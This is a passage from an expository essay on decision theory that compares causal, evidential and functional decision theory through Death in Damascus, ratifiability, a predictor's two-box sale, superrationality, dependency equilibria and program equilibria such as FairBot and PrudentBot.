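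The argument from commitment is weakest where it moves from the claim that you should bind yourself to the claim that you should act as if you had. X gets $1,000,000 in her account by binding herself on Thursday, but if she hasn't done so, refusing the bill on Monday adds nothing to it. A causal theorist can agree that binding herself is worthwhile and still see no reason for her to refuse the bill if she hasn't, and the argument alone doesn't provide one. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to recognise this, since they say the argument gets its force from agents who behave their way ending up with more utility. Whether that is the right measure is a separate dispute.

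The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss, but it isn't decisive. The causal reasoner who signs a contract on Thursday, but would take the bill on Monday if she weren't bound, has the same aims on both days. Only what she can bring about has changed. If she isn't bound, she regrets it, and she can foresee that regret, so in practice CDT gives her a strong reason to acquire habits or a reputation early. If she does, she'll be hard to tell from an FDT agent, except in problems she had no chance to prepare for.

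Barnett proposes a compromise called policy-based causal decision theory. Barnett agrees with CDT that only causal dependence should count, but thinks we should evaluate policies, which cause both the act and any accurate prediction of it. Barnett has AI systems partly in mind, because other agents may be able to copy such a system or read its source code. A program's code exists before anyone predicts from it, and a programmer who chooses that code causes both the prediction and the act. Plain CDT therefore already recommends that the programmer write a program that takes one box.

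The proposal fits X herself less well. If her policy was in place by Friday, it caused the psychologist's forecast, but on Monday she may only be discovering what that policy was. If she is still settling her policy on Monday, it can't have caused anything on Friday.

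## When an opponent predicts the very move you will make

In the games so far, randomising has usually protected X because Y could foresee her probabilities but not the move she would draw. Suppose they play matching pennies, and X wins 1 from Y if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they differ. If Y knows that she shows heads with probability p, he shows the opposite of her likelier face, and she averages −|2p − 1|. She can raise this to 0 by setting p = 1/2. But if he foresees the face itself, he shows the other one, and she loses 1 every round whatever p is.

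The even mix makes heads and tails equally good for Y only while he doesn't know which face X will play. If he does know, X's security level drops from 0 to −1. If he foresees the face with probability q, she averages 1 − 2q a round, so she loses an average of 0.5 a round when he is right three times in four.

People rarely choose randomly enough to avoid being predicted. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) mentions an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

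A player who has to play matching pennies against a perfect forecaster loses 1 under every decision theory. The theories' recommendations differ when she has another option, such as refusing to play or paying for a coin flip that the forecaster can't predict.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought an old story into decision theory in 1978. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a man runs into Death at a market in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man rides all night to Aleppo, where he finds Death waiting. Death explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

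In the philosophers' version, the traveller knows that Death has already forecast where he will be, and that Death's forecasts are almost always right. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let a be the traveller's probability that Death will be in Aleppo. By the CDT formula, staying in Damascus is worth 10a and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − a). Suppose Death's surprise makes the traveller start with a = 0.8. Staying is then worth 8 and fleeing 2, so he decides to stay. But that decision is evidence that Death forecast Damascus. If a falls to 0.1, fleeing is worth 9 and staying 1. If he then decides to flee, a rises and staying is worth more again, so CDT always favours the city he does not expect to choose.

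The traveller has no dominant act, so he needs a probability for where Death is, and that probability changes with his own intentions. Newcomb's problem doesn't have this difficulty, because taking both boxes is better whatever the forecast was.

An evidential reasoner values both cities at about 0 and doesn't mind which he picks. An FDT agent agrees, and neither is more likely to survive than a traveller who follows CDT. So far, the problem for CDT is that it can't give stable advice, but following it leaves the traveller no worse off.

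### Choices that survive being made

Richard Jeffrey, an evidential decision theorist, proposed a test for stable decisions. A decision is *ratifiable* if the chosen act has the highest expected utility, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. Jeffrey hoped the test would make EDT agree with CDT. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent who had decided to take only box B would be nearly certain that it was full, but would still expect to get $1,000 more by taking both.

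Causal theorists adapted the test in the 1980s. Neither city passes it, but tossing a coin does if Death can't foresee how it will land. Once the traveller has decided to toss, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so all his options are worth 5.

Ratifiability resembles the definition of a Nash equilibrium. If Y predicts X well and responds in his own interest, X can expect his best response to whatever strategy she decides on. Her strategy is ratifiable if it is also a best response to his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in matching pennies between two good predictors, the equilibrium strategy of playing heads and tails with equal probability is also ratifiable.

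Brian Skyrms described how an agent might reason her way to such a point, and Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, sets out the procedure as a loop. The agent calculates the expected utility of each act, becomes more confident that she will perform the best one, and revises her probabilities for the forecast to match. She repeats these steps until nothing changes. In the Damascus case, the loop stops when the traveller is equally likely to go to either city.

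Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce hold that in some problems rational deliberation ends like this, with probabilities for acts rather than a single act. The traveller will regret whichever city he ends up in. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the rationality of going there, but Joyce doesn't. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

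*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which these methods can cost a player money. X may take one of three boxes, which a demon has filled based on its prediction of her choice. The table gives her payoff in pounds.

| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 120 | 90 | 100 |
| **Green** | 130 | 70 | 100 |
| **Transparent** | 100 | 100 | 100 |

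If X starts by thinking the three forecasts equally likely, red has the highest expected value, about £103. But as she leans towards red, green looks better, and as she leans towards green, red looks better. The textbook leaves the end of this process as an exercise. If she takes the demon to be infallible, she settles at a probability of two thirds for red and one third for green, where she expects £110 from each. But the demon foresees which of them she will take, so she gets £120 from red and £70 from green, an average of about £103. An evidential reasoner or an FDT agent takes red and gets £120.

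Anyone who had decided on red would expect £130 in the green box, so red isn't ratifiable. Someone certain to take the transparent box expects £100 from every box and has no reason to switch, so that choice is ratifiable. Equilibrium reasoning makes CDT more stable, but a causal decision theorist who uses it can still get less than followers of rival theories when a demon foresees her final move.

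### Paying for an unpredictable coin

Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death" added to the story a merchant who, for a small fee f, will let the traveller's destination depend on a fair coin. In Lu's version, from *On Dicing with Death*, Death has foreseen whether the traveller will accept but can't foresee how the coin will land.

Tossing the coin is worth 5 − f wherever Death is. The values of staying and fleeing, 10a and 10(1 − a), add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. A causal reasoner therefore never pays for the coin, however small the fee. Ahmed thinks the reasoner obviously should, since the coin raises his chance of survival from almost nothing to a half. EDT and FDT both tell him to pay.

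In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) accept the counterexample and use it to motivate functional decision theory (FDT). They think the causal theorist's hypotheses about what depends on what systematically leave too much out. They concede that FDT still lacks an account of what would follow if something logically impossible were true, and a measure of how similar two algorithms are.

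Wolfgang Schwarz defended CDT in a blog post with the same title as Ahmed's paper, *Dicing with death*. If the traveller's deliberation ends in a tie, something else has to break it, and that will look like chance to the traveller. How well he does depends on whether Death can foresee how the tie is broken. Schwarz's average scores are as follows.

| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
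| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The 0 for EDT in the second row is a little unfair. An evidential reasoner who values the two cities equally must also break a tie, and may also survive half the time if Death can't predict how he breaks it.

Ahmed's case is the third row, and Schwarz doubts that CDT really recommends indecision there. An undecided traveller is certain to meet Death, so indecision is worth 0, and setting off for either city looks better. But tossing the coin isn't stable either, because a traveller who is sure he will toss it could go straight to Aleppo and save the fee. So no choice and no state of indecision passes the test. Schwarz admits this is awkward. He suggests that decision theory may give no answer here, or may need an extra rule for ranking unstable options. His own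 measure would rank the coin first.

He also tests the intuition by having the merchant demand something more valuable, the traveller's arms. A traveller who is fairly sure he will agree can see that going straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of survival and let him keep his arms.

Lu objects that the story needs an explanation of how Death can foresee everything except a coin, and that the case for paying may look weaker with one. Unlike a causal reasoner facing Newcomb's problem, the traveller can't ignore how the predictor works.

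Solomon considers a version in which Death can't predict the use of the coin, and ignores the fee. A traveller at even odds thinks he is as likely to be doomed as safe in the city he would choose. Tossing the coin raises his chance of survival from zero to a half if he is doomed there, and lowers it from one to a half if he is safe, so he should be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a city himself. But this argument assumes even odds, while travellers who go straight to a city nearly always die.

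An example on Less Wrong, also called *Death in Damascus*, shows how this instability can lose the traveller money. Besides choosing a city, he can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if he survives. When he gives himself even odds of surviving, he values the ticket at $5.50, so he buys it. Once he has chosen a city, he thinks the ticket is worthless and will sell it back for a cent.

### The two-box sale

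Oesterheld and Conitzer devised a simpler scheme. A seller offers X two boxes at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday he put $3 in each box he predicted she would not buy. If he expected her to buy box 1, only box 2 contains money, and if he expected her to buy neither, both do. They both believe his prediction is 75% accurate. X cares only about how much money she can expect to gain, and the seller can foresee the result of any randomising she does.

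Whichever box she buys has a 25% chance of containing money, so buying it loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An evidential reasoner and an FDT agent both decline to buy.

A causal reasoner uses the probabilities she had before taking her own choice into account. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more. Her expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so according to CDT, she should buy a box.

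She is right about how likely each box is to be full. Suppose that over a hundred sales she buys each box fifty times, and he predicts each box fifty times. Each box is then full in fifty of the sales, but the one she buys is full in only twenty-five, so she pays $100 and gets back $75. She loses money because CDT leaves out the correlation between her choice and the contents. Once she has paid, she takes the correlation into account and concludes that her box is probably empty.

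The seller can still make money if he predicts correctly only 51% of the time, by putting $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. A buyer who follows CDT then values at least one box at a cent or more above its price, so she buys one and loses about a cent per sale on average.

He can also make her loss certain. Suppose he makes his forecast on Sunday, schedules the sale for Tuesday, and on Monday offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. On Monday she knows she will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, since CDT treats a future choice like any other uncertain event. So she pays the $0.20, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

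In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can say that X changes her mind because she can no longer influence the forecast. That explanation fails here because the seller made his forecast before either decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer find no event between Monday and Tuesday that would justify the change in her valuation.

### What the result depends on

If X could toss a coin that the seller couldn't foresee, she would pick a full box at least half the time and gain at least $0.50 on average. But ordinary CDT never requires her to toss it. At best it is indifferent between the boxes and the coin, so she could break the tie by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, and lose money while still following CDT. The seller might also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if he sees one. Tossing it would then *cause* her to lose the $3, so CDT would forbid it and she would have to choose a box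 without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller knows its source code, he can predict its choice perfectly.

The result also depends on X acting on credences that she would revise as soon as she decided. If she revises them as she deliberates, leaning towards box 1 makes box 2 look better, and leaning towards declining makes both boxes look worth buying, so none of her three options is ratifiable. Skyrms's procedure brings her to even odds between the boxes, and she still loses money if the seller can foresee which one she ends up with. By Schwarz's reasoning about the tie-break, even this indecision isn't stable. CDT then no longer recommends buying a box, but it doesn't recommend declining either.

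X could also avoid the loss by binding herself to decline before the seller makes his forecast. If she can't, she might follow a version of CDT under which she carries out on Tuesday the plan she would have chosen on Monday. She would then never pay the $0.20, because refusing both offers is certain to leave her better off. This version wouldn't change her choice in the original sale, where she makes only one decision. It also has the odd consequence that the number of boxes she takes in Newcomb's problem could depend on whether she had made some trivial decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, before the predictor observed her.

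### Caution as a defence

A causal reasoner can decline to buy either box and still take both in Newcomb's problem if she is cautious about her probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a maximin rule in which she considers several sets of probabilities and judges each act by the set that is worst for it. If one set gives box 1 only a 25% chance of being full and another gives box 2 the same chance, buying either box scores −$0.25 and declining scores $0. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better than taking one under every set.

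Solomon makes a related suggestion about a game that Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published in 2019. X can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A predictor has already divided $100 between the boxes. He put it all in B if he expected her to take A, all in A if he expected her to take B, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. CDT always values at least one box at $50 or more, so it never recommends the envelope. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and his errors are evenly split, whichever box she takes pays only $7.50 on average.

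Solomon thinks the envelope appeals to us because it is safe, and shows that a risk-averse version of CDT can recommend it. The theory, due to Lara Buchak, starts from an act's worst outcome and gives less weight to the chance of doing better, for example by squaring it. Suppose X thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. A box then scores 50 × (0.75² + 0.25²) = 31.25, less than the envelope's 40. If X deliberates the way Skyrms describes against a 90% accurate predictor, she ends up about 85% likely to take the envelope. Causal theorists who think this kind of risk aversion is irrational can instead dismiss the preference for the envelope as a mistake.

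Risk aversion gives less protection in the two-box sale. Under the same squaring rule, a box with an even chance of being full scores −1 + 3 × 0.5² = −0.25, so X declines. But once she expects to decline, she thinks both boxes are probably full, and buying looks attractive again. If the seller is right 75% of the time and his errors are evenly split, she ends her deliberation with only about a 5% probability of declining. If she cubes the chances instead of squaring them, that probability rises to about 42%.

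J. Dimitri Gallow and others have proposed ranking options by *how* unstable they are. With two options, the score for each is its expected utility minus the other's, both calculated on the assumption that the agent chooses the option being scored. Suppose the traveller's horse costs 1 and Death is never wrong. Staying scores 0 − 9 = −9 and fleeing scores −1 − 10 = −11, so he should stay. Spencer objected in 2023 that this proposal sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take and that has better prospects than all the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Rhys Borchert argued in 2024 that solutions to unstable problems are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

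### Does the seller exploit her?

X can guarantee herself $0 by declining, whatever the seller predicted. If she can't randomise unpredictably, $0 is her security level, the most she can guarantee. A causal reasoner averages $0.25 less, so by this benchmark the seller exploits her. She is free to decline throughout, but CDT advises against it.

She loses more by following CDT here than in the earlier cases. In Newcomb's problem a causal reasoner still gets the guaranteed $1,000, and a traveller whom Death can always predict has no safe option to give up. The sale is zero-sum in money because the seller gains exactly what she loses. But the minimax guarantee doesn't protect her, since he can foresee her actual move.

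A causal theorist can reply that at least one box always contains $3, so declining is never the best act given the facts. A similar argument is persuasive in Newcomb's problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a hypothetical friend who knows what is in the boxes and would always advise X to take both, so X can follow the advice without hearing it. In the sale, the friend would never advise X to decline, but she would recommend box 1 on some days and box 2 on others, so X can't follow her advice without hearing it. It also isn't always irrational to choose an act that one knows isn't the best. The same textbook describes rescuers who don't know which of two shafts some miners are in. Arguably, they should block neither shaft, although blocking the right one would be better. So one can accept the causal theorist's answer to Newcomb's problem and still refuse to buy a box.

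Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That seems fair if the seller can foresee the buyer's choices and she can't bind herself in time. But the sale doesn't favour any one rival, because she would keep her dollar under EDT, FDT or the version of CDT that evaluates each act by its worst probabilities.

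## Playing against a copy, or against a program that reads yours

The seller in the two-box sale puts his money where he expects X not to look. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, critics of CDT usually imagine a friendlier player, whose move will match the causal reasoner's. The moves may match because the players are copies who reason identically without any contact, or because they are programs that read each other's code before they move. A causal reasoner does much better if she can choose the code that the other player reads, but writers who talk about players "predicting each other" often treat the two cases as one.

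### Copies with no contact

With orthonormal's payoffs (50 each for mutual cooperation, 30 each for mutual defection, and 70 and 10 when only one player defects), an evidential reasoner cooperates, as we saw, once she thinks the chance that Y's choice will match hers is above 75%. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, she cooperates when the chance of a match, q, satisfies

q > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)]

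where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. Here the threshold is 60/80. A causal reasoner defects whatever q is. When exact copies play, two causal reasoners therefore get 30 each, while two evidential reasoners or two FDT agents get 50 each. If we go by what the players take home, this is the rival theories' clearest success in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

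The formula assumes that Y is equally likely to match X whether she cooperates or defects. If he isn't, a high rate of matching may not be a reason to cooperate. Let a be the chance that Y cooperates if X does, and b the chance that he cooperates if she defects. X's expected payoff is 10 + 40a if she cooperates and 30 + 40b if she defects, so an evidential reasoner cooperates only when a exceeds b by more than one half. Suppose nine people in ten cooperate whatever their partners are like. A cooperator then matches her partner 90% of the time, but a and b are both 0.9, so an evidential reasoner defects and expects 66 instead of 46.

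Few people ever face someone whose choices track theirs closely enough. But people routinely copy software, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, and several users may have copies of one program acting for them. A causal reasoner who learns that someone is about to copy her can still bind herself to cooperate. The copy will inherit her commitment, so it causes both of them to cooperate, and she gets 50 instead of 30. Once the copy exists, she can bind only herself, and under CDT she should defect.

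### Building the dependence into game theory

Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that ideal reasoners should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and called this way of thinking superrationality. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, sets out the argument as a short procedure. Each player assumes that there is a single rational answer. The game is the same for both players, so the answer must be too, and they will either both cooperate or both defect. Both do better if they cooperate, so each cooperates. In Hofstadter's argument, the choices match without either player influencing the other, just as two people who add up the same column of figures get the same total.

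A causal theorist can accept every step of the argument for superrationality except the last. Perhaps two rational players must reach the same answer, and that answer is to defect. The superrational player looks for the shared answer with the highest payoff, as though she could choose which answer is rational, while the causal reasoner looks for the act with the highest payoff given whatever the other player has concluded. Superrationality also applies only when both players are superrational, so a superrational player who knows that she faces a causal reasoner defects.

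Hofstadter's procedure works only for symmetric games. Fourny extends it to other games if no player is indifferent between any two outcomes and nobody randomises. He assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly in every possible world, so if one player had chosen differently, the other would have foreseen it. To find the solution, we work out what each player can guarantee with a single move and delete every outcome that gives a player less than that. We repeat this with the remaining outcomes until no more can be deleted. If exactly one outcome survives, Fourny calls it the *perfectly transparent equilibrium*.

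In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 30 by defecting, so the procedure first eliminates the two outcomes in which one player gets 10. Mutual cooperation is then the only remaining outcome in which anyone cooperates, so cooperating guarantees 50. This eliminates mutual defection, which gives each player only 30. The procedure also works for one of Fourny's asymmetric games.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
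|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

X can guarantee 5 by playing Bottom, and Y can guarantee 3 by playing Right. Only three outcomes give them at least that much: (Top, Left), (Bottom, Centre) and (Bottom, Right). Among these, Top guarantees X 6 and Left guarantees Y 8, so only (Top, Left) meets both guarantees. Both players do better there than in the Nash equilibrium, (Bottom, Right), where X gets 5 and Y gets 6. But X could get 7 by switching to Bottom if Y stayed with Left. She stays with Top only because she thinks Y would have foreseen the switch.

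Fourny proves that such an equilibrium is unique if it exists and that no other outcome would benefit one player without hurting the other. Some games have no such equilibrium. One example is a game of Chicken that pays 3 each if both drivers swerve, 1 each if neither does, and otherwise 2 to the one who swerves and 4 to the other. The procedure first deletes the crash. Driving straight then guarantees each driver 4, but no outcome gives 4 to both, so the procedure deletes all the remaining outcomes.

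Fourny points out that players will reach the equilibrium if they believe his assumptions, whether or not these are true. This is a risk as well as an attraction, because a player who wrongly believes them will cooperate with a causal reasoner and get 10.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced *dependency equilibria* in 2003, also to justify cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, according to *Dependency equilibria* (2024). Spohn starts from a joint probability for each pair of moves, whereas in a Nash equilibrium the players' choices are independent. The players then maximise their *conditional* expected payoffs, which means both must satisfy the EDT formula at once, according to *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025).

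Suppose the probability is 3/8 that both players cooperate, 3/8 that both defect, and 1/8 for each of the two mismatches. If X cooperates, Y cooperates with probability 3/4, and she expects 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/4, and she expects 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40. Both acts have the same expected payoff for her, and the same is true for Y, so this is a dependency equilibrium. A similar one exists for every rate of cooperation m between 0 and 1, and in it each player expects 30 + 20m. As m approaches 1, these equilibria approach certain mutual cooperation, which Spohn's definition also counts as an equilibrium. The definition uses limits because a probability conditional on an act that never happens is undefined. As m approaches 0, the equilibria approach certain mutual defection.

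So the concept allows cooperation but doesn't single it out. Having many solutions is typical. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) contrasts the high-dimensional set of solutions to Spohn's equations with the isolated Nash equilibria of most games. Portakal and Sturmfels's *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) quotes Spohn calling the computation of his equilibria "a messy business". The concept also assumes that the players' choices are dependent without explaining why. Spohn traced the dependence to the players' earlier dealings with each other, while *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) traces it to similar decision procedures in agents who never meet. Either could be a good explanation in a particular case, but a player needs some such explanation before she relies on the other's cooperation.

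### When copies would rather differ

Matching isn't always an advantage. *A puzzle for causal decision theory* (Schwarz, 2008) asks what two perfect duplicates should do in this game.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **B** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The duplicates live in identical surroundings in a deterministic universe, and both know it. They are certain to choose alike, so each will get 0 if they choose A or 1 if they choose B. Schwarz thought they should choose B, and felt more confident of this than of taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but he couldn't see how to get that answer from CDT. A causal reasoner who is certain that the other player will choose B would rather choose A and get 2. Once she expects both of them to choose A, she would rather choose B. EDT and FDT recommend B. A commenter suggested tossing coins, then realised this wouldn't help because the duplicates'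 coins would land the same way.

If the players have independent coins, the rival theories lose this advantage. When both choose A with probability p, each averages

4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Even odds, which the commenter suggested, would give 1.25. Against a player who uses the 1/3 mix, A is worth 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 and B is worth 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 4/3. The best shared mix is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and causal reasoners who expect it have no reason to deviate. X can also guarantee 4/3 by using this mix against an opponent who isn't her copy and can't foresee her draw.

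The best shared mix matches the equilibrium because the players in this game always get the same payoff. If X could raise that payoff by playing A with slightly higher probability, it would rise further if both players did so, and the original mix wouldn't have been the best one to share. This argument fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where X can raise her own payoff by lowering Y's.

### Programs that recognise themselves

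Now suppose the players can read each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. In thousands of units, they get 40 each if both give to the climate and 30 each if both give locally. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20 and the other gets 50. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the funds leave the decision to open-source software, each program can examine the other before it allocates any money.

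Game theorists analyse this as a *program game*. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then outputs a move. Preston McAfee described the simplest cooperative program in 1984. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With orthonormal's payoffs, two players who submit it get 50 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 30, so neither gains by switching.

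Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a *program equilibrium* in 2004. It is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, although the resulting moves aren't a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The programs may be copies, but the cooperation doesn't depend on treating a correlation as a reason to act, because Y's program would read and respond to any different program X submitted.

Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem", named after similar results for repeated games. A program equilibrium can give the players any pair of payoffs that some pair of strategies, pure or mixed, would produce, provided each player gets more than the other could limit them to. In the proof, a generalised version of McAfee's program plays its part of the agreed outcome if the two codes are identical and otherwise punishes the other player as severely as it can.

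Unfair outcomes can also be equilibria. X's program might cooperate 60% of the time while Y's always cooperates, which would give X an average of 58 and Y an average of 34. Y gains nothing by submitting a different program, because X's program would then defect and limit Y to at most 30. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Letting the programs read each other's code therefore creates a coordination problem that the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have.

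### Cooperation by proof

An extra space in one copy of McAfee's program makes both copies defect, and two programmers who implemented the same idea in different languages would get 30 each. Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a sturdier program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

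FairBot never cooperates with a defector, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is hard to see. Each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or defended the right one with an invalid argument.

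The two programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" can also prove p. Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and write □p for "p is provable". The argument goes as follows.

1. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of p. Anyone can see this from its code, so the system can prove □p → p.
2. Logicians know how to construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then p", or □ψ → p.
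3. Suppose that ψ is provable. Then the equivalent sentence, □ψ → p, is provable too.
4. If ψ is provable, the system can check the proof and so prove that ψ is provable. In other words, □ψ is itself provable.
5. From □ψ → p and □ψ, the system can derive p. So if ψ is provable, p is provable.
6. By step 1, if p is provable, then p is true. So if ψ is provable, p is true.
7. But that is what ψ asserts, so the system has now proved ψ. By step 6, it can also prove p.

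Each FairBot can find this proof, so each cooperates. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) emphasises, neither has to check that the other is a copy.

The original FairBot could search for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to k characters. The steps above then need proofs of limited length about other proofs of limited length, and these could exceed the limit. Critch shows that they don't when k is large, because writing k takes only about log k characters and the rest of the argument grows slowly enough. When k is too small, both programs defect. Critch also proves that two quite different programs will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if each has a high enough search limit that rises with the length of its opponent's program.

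The outcome depends heavily on the details of such programs. Consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. It looks more generous than FairBot, but with a large enough k, two of them defect against each other, because Löb's theorem now applies to the sentence "this program defects against itself". Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyzed its game against FairBot. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns either program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects, while the other program cooperates and gets 10. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs.

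FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and gets 50 when it could get 70 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only with programs that would cooperate with it and defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots, but defects against unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent, because an opponent that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators would defect against it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes several obstacles to proving that any program of this kind is optimal.

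### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also find out what the other will do by running it, but two programs that do this to each other run forever, as in matching pennies. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, say 1%. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but on average the chain ends after about a hundred programs, when one of them cooperates outright. Each program before it in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate.

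With orthonormal's payoffs, an opponent who always defects against this program averages 30 + 40ε, which is 30.4 when ε is 0.01, and one who always cooperates gets 50. Cooperating is better for the opponent as long as ε is below one half. The drawback is that the program averages 29.8 against the defector, slightly less than its security level of 30.

According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Oesterheld's programs are easy to write and work even against code that is hard to interpret. But they support far fewer equilibria than Tennenholtz's theorem allows, even with two players.

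### What orthonormal's causal program does

Orthonormal wrote a causal reasoner as a program for the tournament described earlier. It has to avoid a problem with statements of the form "if I do this, that will follow", which are automatically true when their first part is false. A program that chooses by proving such statements could prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", take $5 instead, and so make the statement true.

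The causal program works out the payoffs by substituting each possible pair of moves into the code of the game, without having to prove what follows from its own output. It then tries to deduce the other program's move. If it succeeds, it plays the best response to that move. If it fails, it plays its part of a default equilibrium.

This works well in a zero-sum game, or when the other program's move doesn't depend on the causal program's code. Orthonormal also argues that nobody can exploit the causal program, meaning that either it gets at least the payoff of its worst equilibrium, or its opponent gets no more than in that equilibrium. This condition is weaker than a guarantee that the program gets its security level. In Aumann's game, Y can hold the program to 2, one less than its security level, without violating the condition.

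The program always plays a dominant move if it has one, so it defects in every Prisoner's Dilemma. It gets 30 against FairBot. It may be able to prove that FairBot defects, but it doesn't work out what FairBot would do after reading a program that cooperates. Orthonormal considers adding a rule to cooperate with identical code, which would make the program something like McAfee's and gain it 20 against itself but nothing against FairBot. Orthonormal regards this rule as an ad hoc patch. Timeless decision theory is meant to replace it with a general method, in which the program substitutes each of its possible outputs into the other program's prediction as well and compares the results.

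### Can causal reasoners submit these programs?

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that none of this requires a rival to CDT. A causal reasoner will defect if she can only choose between cooperating and defecting, but if she can submit a program, she can submit McAfee's, Oesterheld's or FairBot. The other program reads hers and responds to it, so her choice of program causally affects what the other program does.

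This table shows what a programmer gets by submitting the program on the left when the other player submits the program at the top.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| **Always defects** | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **FairBot** | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| **PrudentBot** | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

If these are the only programs, PrudentBot does at least as well as any other in every column, so a causal reasoner can choose it without predicting what the other player will submit. If she has to choose between FairBot and always defecting, FairBot earns her 20 more when the other player submits FairBot or PrudentBot, and 20 less when he submits an unconditional cooperator. She should then submit FairBot if she thinks he is more likely to submit FairBot or PrudentBot than an unconditional cooperator.

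Critch, by contrast, concludes from the same programs that CDT is inadequate for algorithms that read each other's code. Suppose two FairBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so neither answer affects the other. In purely causal terms, each could raise its payoff from 50 to 70 by printing "defect" instead. But Critch points out that no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it. Cooperating benefits each program because the other reads its code before either prints an answer.

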